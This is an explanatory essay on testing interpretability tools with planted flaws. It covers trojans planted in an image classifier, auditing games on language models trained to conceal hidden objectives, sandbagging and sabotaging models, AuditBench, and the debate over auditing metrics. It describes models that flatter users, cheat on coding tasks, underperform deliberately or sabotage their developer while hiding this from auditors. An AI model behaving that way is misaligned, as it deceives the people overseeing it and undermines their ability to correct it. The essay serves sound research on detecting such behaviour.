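Explanations of a network's units are harder to check, because usually no expert knows what a unit does. Researchers could use the combined estimate to measure precisely how convincing people would find a million explanations. But Hase and Bansal found no clear link between such ratings and understanding, and collecting more ratings would not make them a better measure of it.

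## Are tests with known answers better than human ratings?

Researchers can test explanations without ratings by training a network to have a particular flaw. They then give an interpretability tool to someone who doesn't know what the flaw is and record whether that person finds it. In this test, a convincing but false explanation leads to a wrong answer instead of a high rating.

### Planted triggers in an image classifier

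In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in the image classifier ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. To plant one, they trained the network a little longer on photographs, a small share of which contained the trigger and had the wrong label.

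| Type of trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley face makes any photograph a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Whole photograph redrawn in another style | Elephant skin makes any photograph "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object that was already in the photograph | A fork makes any photograph a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would hardly have revealed the trojans.

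Casper and colleagues then tried nine tools that make or find pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer. Each tool had its own group of 100 people. For each trojan, they saw the tool's ten best pictures and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine tools.

No tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. The group that saw results from all the tools did best, but the difference was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues still recommend combining tools, because different tools succeeded on different trojans in ways that were hard to predict.

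The averages are low partly because no tool helped with the four style triggers. A tool that did no better than chance on those would need to score 69% on the other eight to average 50%. With only twelve trojans, a different choice of triggers could also have changed the tools' ranking.

These results contradict some of the more encouraging results from earlier tests. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study learned a good deal about units from synthetic pictures, but three of the four versions of feature visualisation did poorly here. Pictures of the inner units most closely tied to the wrong answer helped less than pictures of the output unit. People can therefore recognise what a unit responds to and still not find out why the network makes a particular mistake.

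The test still needed people, because CLIP, a model that matches images and text, did worse than the participants when Casper and colleagues gave it the same questions. The multiple-choice format also probably made the task easier than real debugging, where an engineer looking for an unknown fault has no list of options. With eight options to choose from, a blurry yellow disc may be enough to identify a smiley face.

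### Hidden objectives in language models

For language models, researchers run auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. In a 2025 game, researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams found the objective.

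A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately do badly on tests, reports that it could not estimate a detection rate because it had only ten models and one team of auditors. AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found a model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many such agents. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same model it used for the test, so the agent might do worse on others.

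Anthropic later used the game to test natural language autoencoders. In this method, one language model turns another model's internal activity into a written description, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the target as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation made it put chocolate into every recipe and behave oddly in dozens of other ways. AI Beat (2026) reports that auditors using the method found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for other interpretability methods.

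Human ratings would be a particularly poor test of these descriptions. The training began with text in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a model's thoughts might sound like (Dubach, 2026, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*), so the descriptions would probably read like plausible thoughts even if they were wrong. The auditing game shows that they contain some information, although the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time.

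Comparing interpretability tools only with one another leaves out the easier option of questioning the model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) planted secrets in models, such as the user's gender. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped an AI auditor guess them, but a black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, helped more. In this method, the auditor wrote the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue.

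The largest comparison is AuditBench, for which Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either by showing them answers that didn't reveal it or by also penalising answers that did. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

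The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Five white-box tools, which read or change the model's internal activity, had mixed effects.

| How researchers planted and hid the behaviour | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|
| Documents; examples of good concealment | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
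| Conversations; examples of good concealment | Success stayed at about 34% |
| Documents; penalties for revealing answers | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations; penalties for revealing answers | Success fell by 3.8 points |

Averaged over the four kinds of model, the white-box tools made almost no difference to success. The largest drop came from a tool that alters the model's activity to make its answers more honest. It lowered success from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The other four tools must therefore have raised success by about three points on average, which is a small but real benefit if it holds up on other models.

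### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate depends on the investigator as well as the tool. In one AuditBench model that cheats on programming tasks, an SAE showed relevant features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well when tested alone often didn't help the agent. A better investigator might get more from the same tools, so a low score may be weak evidence of how useful a tool would be to a human expert.

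The success rate also depends partly on judgement. In AuditBench, a language model decides whether any of the ten guesses matches the planted behaviour. Comparing a guess with a written answer is probably easier than judging harm, but judges can make systematic mistakes at both.

A test that counts only successes also fails to penalise false alarms. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in 32 medical models, and the AI auditor found them in 96% of runs. It also reported many other problems that a check on the model did not confirm. A hospital that acted on every report would waste much of its effort, so a benchmark should measure precision as well as recall.

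Tests with known answers can include clean models to check whether auditors raise false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had auditors examine three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. That is encouraging, but with three successes out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 29% to 100%. The saboteurs also did not try to hide what they were doing.

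Finding flaws is only one reason to understand a model. A doctor may want to know why a program gave a certain diagnosis, and an engineer may want to change one behaviour without affecting others. A regulator may want evidence that a model has no serious flaws, which is harder to provide because finding every planted flaw doesn't show that no others exist.

An auditor can also win without understanding much about how the model works. The text-completion tool did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, finding it more than 80% of the time. This is likely because these models reproduce parts of the documents when they continue raw text. The auditor then learns what the behaviour is but nothing about the mechanism behind it.

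### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Casper and colleagues warned that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because planting one creates an unusually strong link between trigger and response. There is now direct evidence from language models that how researchers plant a flaw affects how easily others can find it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small language models. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the finished models showed a given quirk about equally often. An investigator using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. The rate was about 11% when they worked the quirk into the later stages of the model's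 ordinary training instead of adding it after that training.

In another version of the experiment, researchers trained a new model on the outputs of a model with the quirk. The new model showed the quirk about as often as the original, but the investigator identified the quirk only 16% of the time. The training method that made quirks easiest to find also varied by quirk. A tool's score on models trained one way is therefore a poor guide to its score on models trained another way.

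Natural behaviours may be even harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a way to test tools on them without planting anything. In one example, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The experiment showed that the misleading names had caused the mistake, and this served as the known answer.

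They collected many such experiments and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Opus could read the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model studied, although all three had helped auditors find planted behaviours. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results.

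Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Narrow training leaves traces of the planted behaviour in the model's activity even when the conversation is about something else, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt. The tools showed the relevant concepts but hardly ever showed that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

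The study covers only behaviours that somebody can explain by editing the prompt, so it doesn't show that the tools are useless for natural flaws. Those behaviours don't require an interpretability tool, because anyone can run the experiment. The tools might be more useful where no such experiment exists, for example to learn whether a model had recognised that it was being tested. Some researchers also value them as a source of ideas to check. But Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases of this and found that Opus could have guessed each explanation from a description of the behaviour.

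### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warn that relying on fixed metrics invites this problem.

Selection alone causes a mild form of it, as with attacks chosen by a judge's score. Let $V$ be how much a tool helps with natural flaws and $E$ the extra help it gives only with planted ones. The benchmark measures $S = V + E$. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed across tools, the best estimate of how far a tool's real value is above average is

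$$\mathbb{E}[V - \bar V \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,(S - \bar S)$$

If $V$ and $E$ vary equally, a tool that scores 20 points above average should be only about 10 points better on natural flaws. Choosing the highest-scoring tool is still sensible. The problem becomes more serious when researchers design tools to raise $S$. If $E$ is easier to raise than $V$, they will put most of their effort into $E$, and scores can rise for years without any improvement on natural flaws.

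Models trained to keep a secret word show how this could happen in interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method that finds the word by picking out concepts that are active just before the model starts to answer but appear nowhere in the conversation. This works because the training makes the word active almost everywhere. If researchers chose their tools by how well they find the secret word, they would favour tools that detect such traces. Those tools would be little help with Gemma's mistake about random numbers, because its cause was in the prompt. The lack of benefit on natural behaviours is what one would expect if this had already happened, although it could have other causes.

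More realistic planted models would reduce the problem, but researchers would then need a way to measure realism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several criteria and finds that they correlate with how easily an auditor can find the planted behaviour. It acknowledges that Goodhart's law may apply to these criteria too, since someone could train a model to meet them without making it more realistic.

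### Is an imperfect metric better than none?

The general argument for metrics is that they let researchers compare methods directly and notice small improvements, which can add up. Progress on ImageNet came from combining many techniques, and researchers could use a shared score to see what each one contributed. Human ratings would often be too noisy to show gains this small.

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, applies this argument to the search for hidden flaws. He proposes that researchers build tools to raise the success rate of AI auditors on a standard set of models. Without such a measure, he argues, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which research is succeeding, and the field follows the opinions of a few leading people, who disagree and may be wrong.

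Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment under Marks's post that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people. He argued that great advances change which questions scientists ask, so nobody could have listed in advance the problems that Darwin's theory of evolution would solve. He wants junior researchers to try to understand AI systems better than anyone else and to learn to judge research for themselves, instead of improving a metric someone else chose. He also sees nothing wrong with widespread disagreement about what to work on when a field is this confusing.

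Marks agreed about bad metrics but said the question is whether this one is bad. He also argued that a good way to show an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can. For example, atomic physicists convinced the world in 1945 with an explosion far larger than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

Ngo's strongest point is that a shared metric leads researchers to make similar mistakes. When researchers follow their own judgement, many will be wrong, but in different ways, and some may find what the others missed. But researchers without a metric still rely on proxies. They have to decide which papers to believe, and they often go by whether the explanations look convincing. Hase and Bansal's experiment gives little reason to trust that impression.

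Other researchers in the same discussion were more worried about the models used for testing than about metrics. Fabien Roger thought building good test models was the hard part, and that a method would usually either work on a given model or fail completely, so small gains would matter less than Marks supposed. AuditBench partly supports Roger. With chat alone, the agent found one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but it found another in 17 of 64, a result between success and complete failure.

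A different objection is that judging tools by their results on a task may discourage research that aims to understand models. Interpretability researchers must compete with black-box methods that skip the extra work of studying a model's internals. A project that teaches us something true about a model but doesn't improve the score may lose support. If that happened often enough, the field would be left with tools that do well on the task, and researchers would learn little about how models work.

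The best reply is that an auditor needs whatever method works, and that a comparison without black-box methods can credit interpretability with gains it didn't produce. *Pando* (2026) points out that an apparent gain from a white-box tool may come only from questioning the model better. In its experiments, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method when the models' explanations of themselves were faithful.

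Supporters of interpretability can answer that future models may hide their aims much better than current ones. Ryan Greenblatt, who otherwise found Marks's proposal reasonable, doesn't expect questioning to work on the systems that worry him most. That is a good reason to keep studying internals even when the scores are poor, but today's results don't yet support the prediction. No tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit.

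The 2026 results support Ngo's worry about this metric. A tool's score depends heavily on how researchers planted the flaw, and the benefit seen in auditing games disappeared on natural behaviours. But researchers needed further tests with known answers to discover this, including a test on natural behaviours supervised by Marks himself. People's ratings of how convincing the tools' descriptions were would not have revealed it, because the descriptions often mentioned the right concepts.

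Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in several different ways, which would make it harder for a tool to succeed by exploiting the traces of one training method. Marks had also suggested using flaws that people discovered only after a model's release, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These flaws arose naturally, and the answers are partly known. However, a newer AI auditor may have been trained on accounts of the GPT-4o case, so researchers would have to keep finding new examples.
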